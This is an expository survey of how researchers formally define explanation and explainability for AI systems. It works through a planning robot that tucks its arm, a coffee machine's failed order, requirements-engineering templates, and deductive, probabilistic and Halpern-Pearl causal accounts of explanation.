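# Defining explanation and explainability formally, for AI systems in general and for automated planning

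## Explanations and automated planners: what has to be defined

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers in the field build tools for this, and they also try to define when a piece of information counts as an explanation and when a system counts as explainable. Some of the most exact definitions come from automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions from an explicit description of a task.

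Suppose a user tells a one-armed robot to carry a block to the other end of a room. The robot picks up the block, folds its arm, lowers itself, drives across and puts the block down. Folding the arm looks pointless, so the user asks why the robot did it. One answer is that the robot cannot drive with its arm out. An engineer might say that an outstretched arm raises the robot's centre of gravity, so it could topple. The programmer might say that the search procedure ranked folding above the other options at that point, and someone else might say that there was no more efficient way to do the job. All of these answers can be true at once, and the robot's behaviour does not determine which one is the explanation.

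A why-question can have several kinds of answer, whether or not it is about a robot. Someone who asks why a pen contains ink could be told that the casing keeps the ink from leaking out, that pens by definition contain ink, that a worker filled it, or that pens are for writing. Miller (2017) uses this example to illustrate Aristotle's four kinds of cause in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. Some answers are inadequate even when they are true. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) reject "because it got me closer to the goal", which is true of almost any step in any sensible plan. In their account, a person who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that they lack and believe the system has.

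### The parts of an explanation

The explanandum is what needs explaining, here the folding of the arm. The explanans is the information that explains it, and the explainee is the person or system that receives that information. So the user's question has one explanandum, one explainee and at least four candidates for the explanans. Miller adds that the word "explanation" covers the mental work of finding causes, the product of that work, and the conversation in which one party passes that product to another. Formal definitions mostly concern the product.

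A definition may describe a single explanation, a good explanation, or an explainable system, and authors who seem to disagree are sometimes defining different things. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines all three. In the first version of these definitions, an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of an explanandum (the thing to be explained), given a context and a goal. A good explanation must also be correct and help measurably. A system is explainable if it or another system has the means to produce explanations of it. In the paper's example, a coffee machine ignores an order, and a phone app later tells the customer that the machine was still being cleaned.

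Leue and colleagues first separate explanations from good explanations, but their final definition merges them again by requiring provably correct information and a measurable gain in understanding. Suppose the robot's user hears a false but plausible story about the arm, and it helps the user predict what the robot will do. That story could still be a bad explanation under the first version, but it is not an explanation at all under the final one. The first version seems more convenient for studying bad explanations, since researchers cannot count how often explanations mislead if the misleading ones do not qualify.

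Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, attach the quality conditions to explainability rather than to explanation itself. They define an explanation as any representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose, so an explanation need not be accurate. A model is explainable if there exists an explanation of it that is accurate, that the audience can understand and that serves its purpose. A model can therefore be explainable although nobody has yet explained it, much as an equation can be solvable although nobody has solved it. Merry and colleagues reserve the word "explained" for a model that already has a verified explanation.

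Researchers use "interpretability" in different ways. Miller equates it with explainability and borrows a definition of it as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Other work, such as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), reserves "explainable AI" for methods applied after the fact to a model too opaque to read, and "interpretable AI" for models that people can follow directly. People who work with these systems are split as well. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study with 15 participants, found that 7 accepted the two words as interchangeable and 10 tied interpretability to a model's inner workings. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, attributes the differences largely to the intuitions of separate disciplines.

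In the broad sense, a system is explainable if someone can give suitable explanations of it, whether those explanations come from a model that is easy to read or from a tool added later. Calling a model interpretable in the narrow sense is a weaker claim than it seems. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that people who call a model interpretable rarely state which interpretations it supports.

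### What a formal definition is for

The most practical use of a formal definition is deciding whether a particular model is explainable. According to Merry and colleagues, the usual test for a whole model is still "we know it when we see it", which no auditor can apply. Their criterion requires a verified account of every part of a model and of how the parts combine. Researchers have traditionally counted regression models as explainable and neural networks as opaque, but by this criterion a large regression might fail and a sparse neural network might pass.

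A formal definition also makes it possible to prove theorems. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview of explanation methods with formal guarantees, argues that trustworthy AI needs rigorous definitions, rigorous computation of explanations and certification of the results. The last two depend on the first, because nobody can certify that a program's output is an explanation without first defining what an explanation is. The theorems can be discouraging. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and co-authors on algorithmic recourse, the problem of finding the smallest intervention that would change a decision, such as turning a refused loan into an approved one. Stating the problem formally allowed Karimi and co-authors to show that solving it in general requires perfect knowledge of the causal process behind the data, which observation alone cannot provide.

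Explanation methods also can't be ranked if each one defines its own success. LIME, a popular tool, explains one prediction of a complicated model by fitting a simple model around that prediction and highlighting the input features that count most in the simple model. Haufe and colleagues object that LIME's inventors never defined which features are correct to highlight, so a feature's importance is whatever the algorithm computes.

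A definition may be precise and support good theorems but still fail to address the question the robot's user was asking. Haufe and colleagues concede that no formal check can establish that a formalization matches what its users wanted to know.

### Classical planning

Classical planning is the simplest form of automated planning. It assumes that the planner has a complete description of the starting situation and that each action has only one possible outcome.

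A task description begins with a finite list of facts (the literature calls them fluents), which are yes-or-no statements such as "the robot is at location 1". A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, and any fact missing from the set is false. An action *a* has four parts:

- preconditions pre(*a*), the facts that must hold before the agent can perform it
- add effects add(*a*), the facts it makes true
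- delete effects del(*a*), the facts it makes false
- a cost *c*(*a*), a positive number

The agent can perform *a* in state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, meaning that every precondition is among the facts that hold. The next state is then

(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones.

The initial state *I* contains the facts that hold at the start. The goal *G* contains the facts that must hold at the end, when any other fact may be true or false. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) writes the full planning model as *M* = ⟨*F*, *A*, *I*, *G*, *C*⟩, for facts, actions, initial state, goal and costs. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can perform in order from *I* and that ends in a state containing *G*. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A plan is optimal if no other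 plan costs less, and a task can have several optimal plans. Because costs and preconditions are part of the model, a plan that is optimal in one model may be suboptimal or fail in another.

Researchers usually write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description has a domain part, with the general actions, and a problem part, with the objects, initial state and goal of one task. The actions take parameters, so a single "move" action with a "from" and a "to" covers every pair of locations. Because planners share this language, an explanation tool doesn't have to be built for one particular planner. The framework in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), for example, works with any planner and domain that conform to PDDL 2.1. PDDL is still used now that language models can write it. *UniDomain* (2025) prompts a language model to revise a PDDL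 domain for a single-armed robot and write the problem file from a picture of the scene.

### The Fetch robot

The robot with the folding arm is the Fetch, a real research robot that Zebra Technologies no longer sells or supports as of 2024, according to Fetch Robotics' *Fetch & Freight Manual*. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) used it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* for an example that later work on explaining plans took up. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call it a toy example, and the example is small enough for a reader to check every claim about it by hand.

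At the start the block and the robot are both at location 1 and the robot's hand is empty. The goal has one fact in it: the block is at location 2. The model of Chakraborti and colleagues includes these actions:

- **Move** takes the robot from one location to another. Its preconditions are that the robot is at the first location, that its arm is tucked and that its body is low (the model's word is "crouched"). It adds the fact that the robot is at the second location and deletes the fact that it is at the first.
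- **Tuck** has no preconditions. It makes two facts true at once, "arm tucked" and "crouched", since the torso has to come down for the arm to rest on the base.
- **Crouch** has no preconditions either, and makes only "crouched" true.

The plan also uses pick-up and put-down, for which the obvious definitions are enough. To pick up a block, the robot must have an empty hand and be at the block's location, and it then holds the block. Putting the block down reverses this at the robot's current location. Let every action cost 1. Chakraborti and colleagues give the following optimal plan.

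| Step | Action | Facts that hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | robot at 1, block at 1, hand empty |
| 1 | pick up block | robot at 1, holding block |
| 2 | tuck | robot at 1, holding block, arm tucked, crouched |
| 3 | move from 1 to 2 | robot at 2, holding block, arm tucked, crouched |
| 4 | put down block | robot at 2, block at 2, hand empty, arm tucked, crouched |

The plan costs 4, and no plan costs less. The only way to achieve the goal is to put the block down at location 2. To do this, the robot must be holding the block, so it must pick it up, and it must be at location 2, so it must move. It can move only with its arm tucked, which is not an initial fact, and only the tuck action makes it true. Every plan therefore contains all four actions. Each action costs 1 here, but the plan would be optimal for any positive costs.

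This is not the only optimal plan. Under these definitions, the robot could also tuck its arm before picking up the block, for the same cost of 4. That order makes little physical sense, but the model allows it. Optimality explains why tuck is in the plan, but not why it comes second. An onlooker who does not know that driving requires a tucked arm will expect a three-step plan and find the extra step odd.

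### Why planners make a good test case

A planner works from a model that someone has written in terms a person can read. Fox and colleagues connect this with planning researcher Drew McDermott's maxim that such models should contain "axioms, not advice". The model describes what the agent can do and what follows from it, but leaves out hints about how to search for a plan. A reader can therefore test a proposed explanation against the model without knowing how the planner works. For example, a reader can check whether tuck supports move by comparing the add effects of tuck with the preconditions of move. The learned weights of a neural network have no such labels, so the first difficulty in explaining a network is identifying its parts.

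This advantage has limits. Fox and colleagues point out that people thoroughly understand the theory of linear programming, a standard method of optimization, yet its results are still hard to explain without appealing to authority. Plan size is another obstacle. Baier, Keane and colleagues note in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that it is not trivial even to communicate a plan with hundreds or thousands of steps, let alone justify it. Planning makes the model open to inspection, so it is easier to see which parts of the problem of defining explanation remain.

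### Explaining the plan, the algorithm or the model

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a planner as an algorithm that takes a planning problem and a required property, such as optimality, and returns a plan. When a user asks of the robot, "why did it fold its arm?", the question may be about the plan, the algorithm or the model, and the wording doesn't show which.

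If the question is about the plan, the answer is that tuck makes true a fact that move requires, and this holds for any planner that produces the same plan. If the question is about the algorithm, the answer has to describe the search: which partial plans the program considered, how it estimated the remaining distance to the goal, and why it selected tuck. Another planner might find the same four steps through a different search, and the answer would then be different. Chakraborti and colleagues, in the same 2020 survey, associate explanations of the algorithm with the people who design and debug planners, and explanations based on the model with end users. Fox and colleagues say that retelling the algorithm's steps in plain English is generally not what a questioner needs. A definition of explanation that refers only to the plan and the model applies to every planner, while one that refers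 to the search has to follow the details of a particular program.

Finally, the user may accept that the robot has to tuck before it moves, but ask why. The explanandum is now the precondition in the model that served as the explanans for the previous question. The PDDL description contains this precondition but no reason for it. The reason is physical. In its safety guidance, Fetch Robotics tells operators to lower the robot's spine and tuck its arm on ramps, to keep the centre of gravity as low as possible. The planning model requires the same posture for every move, even on level floors. A planner could not work out from the model alone whether that is a sensible precaution or an error in the model.

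## Stating who is told what, and for what purpose

A user who asks why a robot folded its arm may only want to hear that the robot cannot drive with its arm out. That answer does not explain the folded arm to an engineer who suspects a mistake in the planning model, because the engineer has already read that precondition and wants to know whether it belongs there. Anyone who defines explanation therefore has to decide early whether it is relative to a person, a group, a situation, a purpose, or several of these.

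Requirements engineers, who specify what software must do before it is built, have thought a lot about this decision. They class explainability as a non-functional requirement, meaning a demand on the quality of a system, like security or usability. If a customer asks only for "an explainable system", testers have nothing specific to check. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) started from the problem that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability. They hoped that a more exact account would eventually support certification.

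### Definitions with blanks to fill in

A simpler version by Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, is the easiest to start from. It has two parts:

- A representation *E* of some information is an explanation of *X* for a target group *G* if and only if every representative member of *G* who processes *E* comes to understand *X*.
- A system is explainable by a means *M*, with respect to *X* and *G*, if and only if *M* can produce such an *E*.

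Their example is a navigation system that takes a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it has received a traffic message about an accident. The message log contains that fact in a form that only an engineer can read, so the log explains the detour to engineers but not to ordinary drivers. A symbol on the map explains it to the drivers. The log and the symbol carry the same information, which is why the definition separates information from its representation. Information in this sense cannot be false, so a made-up story about the detour does not qualify. The word "representative" means that the symbol still counts if a typical driver understands it, even if a few drivers cannot read maps.

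Later definitions keep this form and change the blanks. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, read 229 papers and then discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. They concluded that there are several complementary definitions rather than one, so they wrote a template whose variables each project sets. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, adapted the template for hospital robots, among other systems. Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff added a goal in 2024, and Leue and colleagues merged all of these in 2026. The table takes its wording of Köhl's and Schwammberger's definitions from the comparison by Leue and colleagues.

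| Definition | What needs explaining | Who must understand | Other blanks | What the explanation must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | *X*, with respect to an aspect *Y* | any representative of a group | context, means | understanding |
| Chazette and colleagues | an aspect of the system | an addressee | context, explainer | the ability to understand |
| Bersani and colleagues | *X* | a group | context, means | *X* becomes interpretable |
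| Schwammberger and co-authors | *X* | a group | context, means, goal | *X* becomes understandable |
| Leue and colleagues | *X*, belonging to a named system | a representative of a group | two contexts, means, goal | a contribution to understanding |

Only Köhl and colleagues have a separate blank for the aspect. The others lose little by including it in the explanandum, since "the failed order, with respect to its cause" can serve as a single *X*. A separate blank is still useful because an engineer who has to fill in *Y* must say whether the question about the robot's arm concerns the plan, the search or the model.

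### One coffee machine, several verdicts

One test for these definitions is whether the coffee machine in the paper by Leue and colleagues is explainable. The machine ignored an order during cleaning. The customer, Bob, gave up at the terminal and learned the reason only later, from the smart-home app on his phone.

All of these definitions allow the explanation to come from the app instead of the coffee machine. Bohlender and Köhl had already allowed the means to be another system or a human expert, with the printed manual as an example, and Bersani and colleagues allowed the same. Leue and colleagues are therefore not quite right to present the separation of the two systems as a change from all earlier definitions. The grammatical subject of their 2026 definition is the system that produces the explanation, so read literally, it makes the app explainable and not the coffee machine. Their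 list of requirements, however, makes clear that they mean the machine.

Most of these authors call a system self-explainable if it produces its own explanations. The coffee machine does not meet this definition. But if an engineer defines the system as the whole smart home, including both the app and the machine, then that system is self-explainable.

Bob now knows that cleaning blocked his order, but he may still wonder why the terminal gave him no hint. If *X* is the failed order, he understands it, and the definitions agree. If *X* is everything the machine did that morning, he understands only part of it. This satisfies the definition by Leue and colleagues, which requires a contribution to understanding, but not the one by Köhl and colleagues, which requires understanding itself. Leue and colleagues took their wording from Chazette's doctoral thesis because explaining usually takes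 several exchanges. It fits real conversations better but is very easy to satisfy, since a red light on the machine would also contribute something. The 2021 definition by Chazette and colleagues is neater. The explainer gives a "corpus" of information, so several messages can count together as one explanation, and the addressee has to understand by the end.

Suppose next that Bob cannot read the language of the app. The machine is then not explainable to Bob, but it is still explainable to consumers as a group, as long as a typical consumer can read the message. Manufacturers need the group version because they cannot test a product on every future customer, but a verdict about typical consumers does not settle Bob's complaint. Bohlender and Köhl admit that engineers can rarely specify the characteristics of a group precisely, so people can disagree about who is typical.

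The notification also came too late to get Bob a coffee. Bohlender and Köhl saw this gap in their own definition, which counts a system as explainable even if the means could produce an explanation but fails to do so when someone asks. Specifying a context closes the gap. By the definition of Köhl and colleagues, the machine is not explainable in the context "standing at the terminal", because nothing produced an explanation there.

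Authors mean different things by "context", though. For Chazette and colleagues, it is the situation of the person who hears about an event. It consists of a person, a system, a task and an environment, and time pressure and high stakes can affect it. Bersani and colleagues mean the context of the event itself, which is the surroundings that influence the system's behaviour, such as the speed and starting position of a robot and a nurse. The main advantage of Leue and colleagues' version is that it gives each context its own symbol. This lets them properly describe Bob's case, in which the order failed in one situation, he read the message in another, and the explanation came after its explanandum.

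When a definition includes a goal, we can judge an explanation good for one purpose and useless for another. Bob's message may keep his trust but fail to get him a coffee before work. But goals such as trust and satisfaction, which Leue and colleagues list for the coffee machine, are risky, because Bob might be happier with a flattering lie. In their literature review, Chazette and colleagues found that explanations can lead users to agree with a system's wrong suggestions. A definition with a goal therefore also needs a condition on truth, which Leue and colleagues add only in their final version.

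### Audience, language and purpose

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, came to the problem from medicine, where teams work better if their members share an understanding of the task. They complain that existing definitions call things understandable without saying to whom. They make every explanation relative to a purpose, an audience and a language, which can include charts and formulas. Their 2025 paper builds their conditions for a good explanation into its definition of an explainable model, and writes the context as a triple (*A*, *L*, *P*), for audience, language and purpose.

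The requirements engineers' definition has no separate blank for the language of an explanation, although language matters in practice. A handbook for doctors in New Zealand turns a statistical model of heart disease risk into colour-coded charts, from which doctors and patients can read a risk band such as 2.5–5%. The charts are less precise than the formula but accurate to the width of the band. Patients who cannot read a regression formula can read the charts, so whether the model is explainable to them depends on the language used.

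The right way to test an explanation depends on its purpose. Merry and colleagues discuss LYNA, a neural network that highlights possible cancer in images of lymph nodes. Its developers did not state whether the highlighting was meant only to help pathologists find cancer or also to show them why a region looks cancerous. The right test for the first purpose is a randomized trial, while the test for the second might be whether pathologists form new hypotheses about how the cancer develops.

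This account, from Merry and colleagues, does not specify who or what gives the explanation. If the coffee machine's app and manual disappeared, they would still call its control program explainable, because someone could write a good explanation of it. Bohlender and Köhl explicitly reject this. They hold that an explanation existing in theory is not enough, and that something or someone must be able to produce it. An auditor examining a design may need to know only that an explanation exists in theory, but Bob needs someone or something that can give him one.

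The definitions also differ on Bob's message. Merry and colleagues call an explanation "accurate" if a person could use it to reproduce the model's results. Bob can work out from the message only that the machine refuses orders during cleaning. The message may explain one order well without being a good explanation of the control program.

### Interpretability as a number

Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (2020), use functions where the other authors use words. An agent *A*, which may be a person or a program, assigns each object *X* a degree of interpretability *I*<sub>*A*</sub>(*X*) between 0 and 1. To explain a model *M* on a set of inputs *Z* is to produce another model *M*′ for the same task. The explanation is admissible if the two models behave almost alike on *Z*:

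Δ*f*(*M*(*Z*), *M*′(*Z*)) < δ,

where Δ*f* measures the difference in performance and δ is a small threshold. It is clear to *A* if *M*′ has some representation *R*′ that *A* finds easier than the original representation *R* by more than a margin ε:

*I*<sub>*A*</sub>(*R*′) − *I*<sub>*A*</sub>(*R*) > ε.

The two conditions separate what is true of the models from what suits the agent, but both have weak points. Ciatto and colleagues say that nobody needs to measure *I*<sub>*A*</sub>, because all that matters is which of two things *A* finds easier. However, the clarity condition subtracts one value from another, and an order alone does not determine the size of that difference.

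The admissibility condition is too easy to meet when *Z* is small. Let *M* be the coffee machine's controller and let *Z* contain only Bob's order. The rule "the machine refuses every order" gives the same output as the controller on that one input, so it is admissible for any δ. Bob would also find it very clear, but it is false on every morning when the machine is not cleaning itself. Bohlender and Köhl would reject the rule because it misrepresents the machine. To exclude it, Ciatto and colleagues would have to choose a larger *Z*, and their framework does not specify how large.

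### The undefined word

All these definitions depend on a word ("understand", "interpretable" or "clear") that they leave more or less undefined. Merry and colleagues criticize Guidotti and co-authors for defining explanation in terms of comprehensibility, interpretability and understandability in turn, without formally defining any of them. But their own definition relies on "understandable by the audience" without defining it further, so a critic can fairly say that they have only renamed the problem.

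Bohlender and Köhl raise this objection to their own definition. They concede that it moves the difficulty elsewhere, but argue that this is an improvement because psychologists already study understanding. They add that the definition shows whose judgement counts. If the audience is engineers, the engineers can say what makes them understand, and for lay users one should turn to psychology. They insist that feeling one has understood is not enough. One could instead look at effects, such as whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after reading the explanation, but they caution that an engineer who receives the finished fix can install it without understanding the bug.

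Leue and colleagues try to fill the gap with a condition based on work by Speith and co-authors. Under this condition, a person understands something if and only if they have one or more "understanding-related abilities", which range from recognizing content to designing something with it. This is a weak definition, because the word "understanding" appears on both sides and a single modest ability is enough to meet it. It is more useful as a list from which whoever writes a requirement can pick the ability they need.

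A coffee machine's specification might then read: "Of adult customers who read the message within an hour of a failed order, nine in ten can say why it failed and when to try again." That sentence specifies the explanandum, the group, the context and two abilities, and a tester can check whether it is true. The customer and the manufacturer may still disagree about whether it captures all of understanding, but they can argue about that before anyone builds the machine. The best defence of the schemas seems to be that anyone who uses them has to choose a test for understanding, even though the schemas don't define it.

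Bersani and colleagues define a requirement as *Q* ≥ ε, where *Q* is the quality of the explanation and the stakeholder sets the threshold ε. In their hospital example, a robot and a nurse compete for the same medical kit, and the explanation names the factors that decided who got it, such as the robot's speed. The nurse rates a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, and the system passes if the average is at least 4. This is easy to check, but it measures how the nurse feels about the explanations, which Bohlender and Köhl had warned against. An alternative is to generate several explanations of the same case and require that they vary little, but explanations can agree without helping the nurse understand what happened.

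### A property of the system or a relation to its audience

If the same log explains a detour to an engineer but not to a driver, explainability seems to depend on who receives the explanation. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, take this view furthest. They define explainability as the process by which people reach understanding by reasoning about transparent insights into a system, using their background knowledge in a particular context. Transparency alone is not enough. Anyone can watch an object fall from a table, but how much they understand depends on how much physics they know. Sokol and Flach compare testing understanding to school exams, which assess the teaching and the pupils together.

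Sokol and Flach also object to sorting systems into black boxes and transparent ones, because a company's secret program may be opaque to its customers but clear to the people who wrote it. Even one person can have different kinds of understanding. Knowing that the switch turns on the bulb is enough to use a lamp, but someone who knows about circuits can apply that knowledge to other devices.

A system can therefore become explainable without changing. If Bob takes a maintenance course, the coffee machine's raw error log will become an explanation of its failures for him. A manufacturer could name its own engineers as the audience and then advertise the machine to everybody as "explainable". A definition that requires the audience to be named does not prevent this, but it lets people see that the claim covers only the engineers.

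Whether people can understand a model depends on the model as well as the audience. Merry and colleagues imagine a regression with 10,000 terms and many complex interactions, which even trained statisticians would probably fail to understand, mostly because of the model itself. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey by Barredo Arrieta and co-authors, calls understandability "a two-sided matter" for this reason. The truth of an explanation does not depend on the audience. Whether cleaning blocked Bob's order is a fact about the machine, and it is the same for Bob, a technician and a court.

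Once a project has filled in every blank, the relation becomes a property of the system, such as whether this version of the machine can explain failed orders to typical customers through the app. Bohlender and Köhl expect particular fields to eventually agree on standard entries for what needs explaining and to whom. People could then call a system simply "explainable" and mean something definite.

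## Choosing the relation that makes something an explanation

Suppose the maker of Bob's coffee machine has specified that the app should explain a failed order to the typical customer, and for what goal. The app could still send many true and readable messages. "The machine was cleaning itself" explains the failed order, but "the machine is made of steel" does not, so a definition must also state how an explanans has to be connected to its explanandum. The main candidates are logical deduction, a rise in probability, causation, and the kind of relevance the questioner has in mind.

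### Deduction from laws

When someone dips a thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms too, and it expands more than the glass did. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, take this account as typical of scientific explanation. It combines particular facts, such as the tube being made of glass, with general laws about heat and expansion, and the behaviour of the mercury follows from the two together. They set four conditions:

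- **R1.** The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- **R2.** The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
- **R3.** Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
- **R4.** Every sentence in the explanans is true.

They considered requiring strong evidence instead of R4, but then an explanation could be correct until new evidence arrived and incorrect afterwards, which is not how people talk. They held that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" is incomplete by this standard, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

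The best-known counterexample is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. A pole 10 metres high stands in sunlight arriving at 45 degrees. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow must be 10 metres long, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. Given the angle and a 10-metre shadow, the same law also implies that the pole is 10 metres high. This second derivation meets all four conditions as well as the first, but the length of the shadow does not explain the height of the pole.

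A similar problem arises with the Fetch robot. Its planning model allows it to drive only with its arm tucked. This rule and the fact that it drove imply that its arm was tucked. But the deduction would be equally valid if a technician had pushed the arm in by hand, so it can't explain why the robot tucked it.

### Raising the probability of the explanandum

In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors (1980) argues that nobody can tell whether some sentences explain others without knowing what the questioner already believes. The explanans has to make the explanandum more credible relative to those beliefs. In one of his examples, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. Johansson's years of work in asbestos manufacturing explain the illness to a stranger, but not to a colleague who already knew about them.

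The 1988 version of this account, which Halpern and Pearl restate in *Causes and Explanations* (2008), uses two sets of beliefs. Pr stands for the questioner's beliefs now, and Pr⁻ for what they would believe if they had not learned of the explanandum *E*. The second set is necessary because the probability of something certain cannot rise. Then *C* explains *E* if

1. Pr(*E*) = 1, so the questioner is sure that *E* happened;
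2. 0 < Pr(*C*) < 1, so the questioner is unsure about *C*;
3. Pr⁻(*E* | *C*) > Pr⁻(*E*), so learning *C* would have made *E* more likely.

Halpern and Pearl object that this confuses correlation with causation. A falling barometer raises the probability of rain, so it would explain the rain to anyone who had not yet looked at the barometer. They also repeat Chajewska and Halpern's objection that a fact can explain itself if an unrelated fact is added to it. If a forest fire has any explanation at all, then "the forest burned and the ranger owns a dog" explains why the forest burned, as long as the questioner is unsure whether the ranger owns a dog. This explanation gets the highest possible score because it raises the probability of the fire to 1.

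### Causes and interventions

A barometer reading does not explain the rain, because moving the needle would not stop the rain. James Woodward's 2003 theory of explanation builds on this idea. In a passage quoted in *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022), Woodward requires an explanation to answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question" by showing how the explanandum would have changed if someone had changed the factors in the explanans. A flagpole's height helps explain the length of its shadow because cutting the pole in half would also halve the shadow, but the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height, since the shadow changes as the sun moves and the pole stays the same.

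A structural causal model makes such questions precise. It has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that computes its value from the others. Take a forest fire that lightning or a dropped match may start. The endogenous variables are *L* (lightning), *MD* (match dropped) and *FF* (forest fire), each 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If either is enough to start a fire, the equation is

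*FF* = max(*L*, *MD*),

and if a fire needs both, because the wood is wet, it is

*FF* = min(*L*, *MD*).

The weather and the arsonist's state of mind are exogenous. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and recomputing the other variables. Setting *FF* to 0, for example by sending a fire engine, leaves *L* and *MD* unchanged, so the model captures the direction from cause to effect, which deduction did not.

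Under the simplest test, which lawyers call the but-for test, something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. The test fails when lightning and a match start a fire together and either would have been enough, because removing only one still leaves a fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow the test to set other variables to values they did not actually have, within limits. With the match removed, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning counts as an actual cause.

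### Halpern and Pearl's definition

A cause is not yet an explanation. Halpern and Pearl, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2005, treat an explanation as a fact the explainee is unsure of that would be a cause if it were true. They represent the explainee by a set *K* of contexts. "Context" here has a narrower meaning than in requirements engineering: it is one setting of the exogenous variables, and *K* contains every setting that the explainee considers possible. A fact or combination of facts *X* = *x* explains *φ* relative to *K* if it meets four conditions:

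- **EX1.** *φ* is true in every context in *K*. The explainee takes the fire as established.
- **EX2.** In every context in *K* where *X* = *x* is true, it is a sufficient cause of *φ*. In this paper that means an actual cause, possibly with irrelevant facts added.
- **EX3.** No smaller part of *X* = *x* satisfies EX2.
- **EX4.** *X* = *x* is true in some contexts in *K* and false in others, so the explainee does not know it yet but has not ruled it out.

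Halpern and Pearl work through several fires with two arsonists. The table puts lightning in place of one of them.

| What can start a fire | What the explainee considers possible | Explanations include |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning or a match | lightning only; match only; both | lightning; the match |
| Lightning and a match together | both | none |
| Lightning and a match together, or a campfire | lightning and a campfire; a match and a campfire; lightning and a match | lightning with the match; the campfire |

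In the first case, lightning meets all four conditions: there is a fire in all three contexts, lightning is a cause wherever it struck, it is a single fact, and the explainee is unsure whether it struck. The match meets them too. In the second case, the explainee can work out from the fire that both events happened, so EX4 rules out both as explanations. In the third case, lightning alone is not an explanation, because in one context it struck but the campfire caused the fire.

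In the third case, "Lightning struck and there was no campfire" also meets the four conditions, since it is true only in the context where lightning and a match burned the forest together. This answer is less welcome because the explainee has to deduce that a match was involved.

The answer also depends on what the explainee knows about mechanisms. Mr Johansson's colleague knows about the job but may not know that asbestos causes cancer. To handle such cases, Halpern and Pearl let *K* contain different causal models as well as different contexts, so an explanation can include causal information along with particular facts. There is a close parallel in planning, where an explainee may be wrong about the actions a robot has.

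Everyday explanations often fail EX2. For example, most people would accept a holiday in the Canary Islands as the reason Victoria is tanned. But if the explainee thinks it may have been cloudy there and Victoria may have used a tanning salon, the holiday is not a cause of the tan in every context the explainee considers possible. Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation and measure its goodness as the probability, given the holiday, of the contexts in which it explains the tan. If the chance of sun was 0.9, the goodness is 0.9.

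The modeller's choice of variables also matters. With a separate variable for each arsonist, "there was an arsonist" cannot explain the fire, because the definition does not allow explanations of the form "either this one or that one". It can if the modeller replaces the two variables with a single one for "someone dropped a match". Halpern and Pearl also describe a television that sometimes loses its picture for unknown reasons. While those reasons remain exogenous, a lost picture may have no explanation. Once the modeller names them and adds an endogenous variable for them, the name becomes an explanation, even though it adds no knowledge about televisions. Halpern and Pearl compare this with attributing events to gods and giving medical names to clusters of symptoms. A company could do the same by adding a variable called "risk profile" to its model of a loan decision.

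### Counterexamples and repairs

The definition of explanation has changed since 2005, partly because the definition of cause it relies on has changed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) introduced the third version of the definition of cause, in which the test may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. When lightning and a match coincide and either would have been enough to start the fire, the two together are now the cause, and neither is a cause alone.

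Halpern then revised the definition of explanation in a 2016 book, and *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) restates the revised version. Its main new condition is that intervening to make *X* = *x* true would bring about *φ* in every situation in *K*, including those where *φ* did not happen. Only one part of *X* = *x* has to belong to a cause. An explanation that the explainee could already infer from the explanandum still counts, but is called "trivial". For example, if the fire needs both the lightning and the match, and the explainee knows that lightning struck, the revised definition gives the match as a trivial explanation, while the original gives no explanation.

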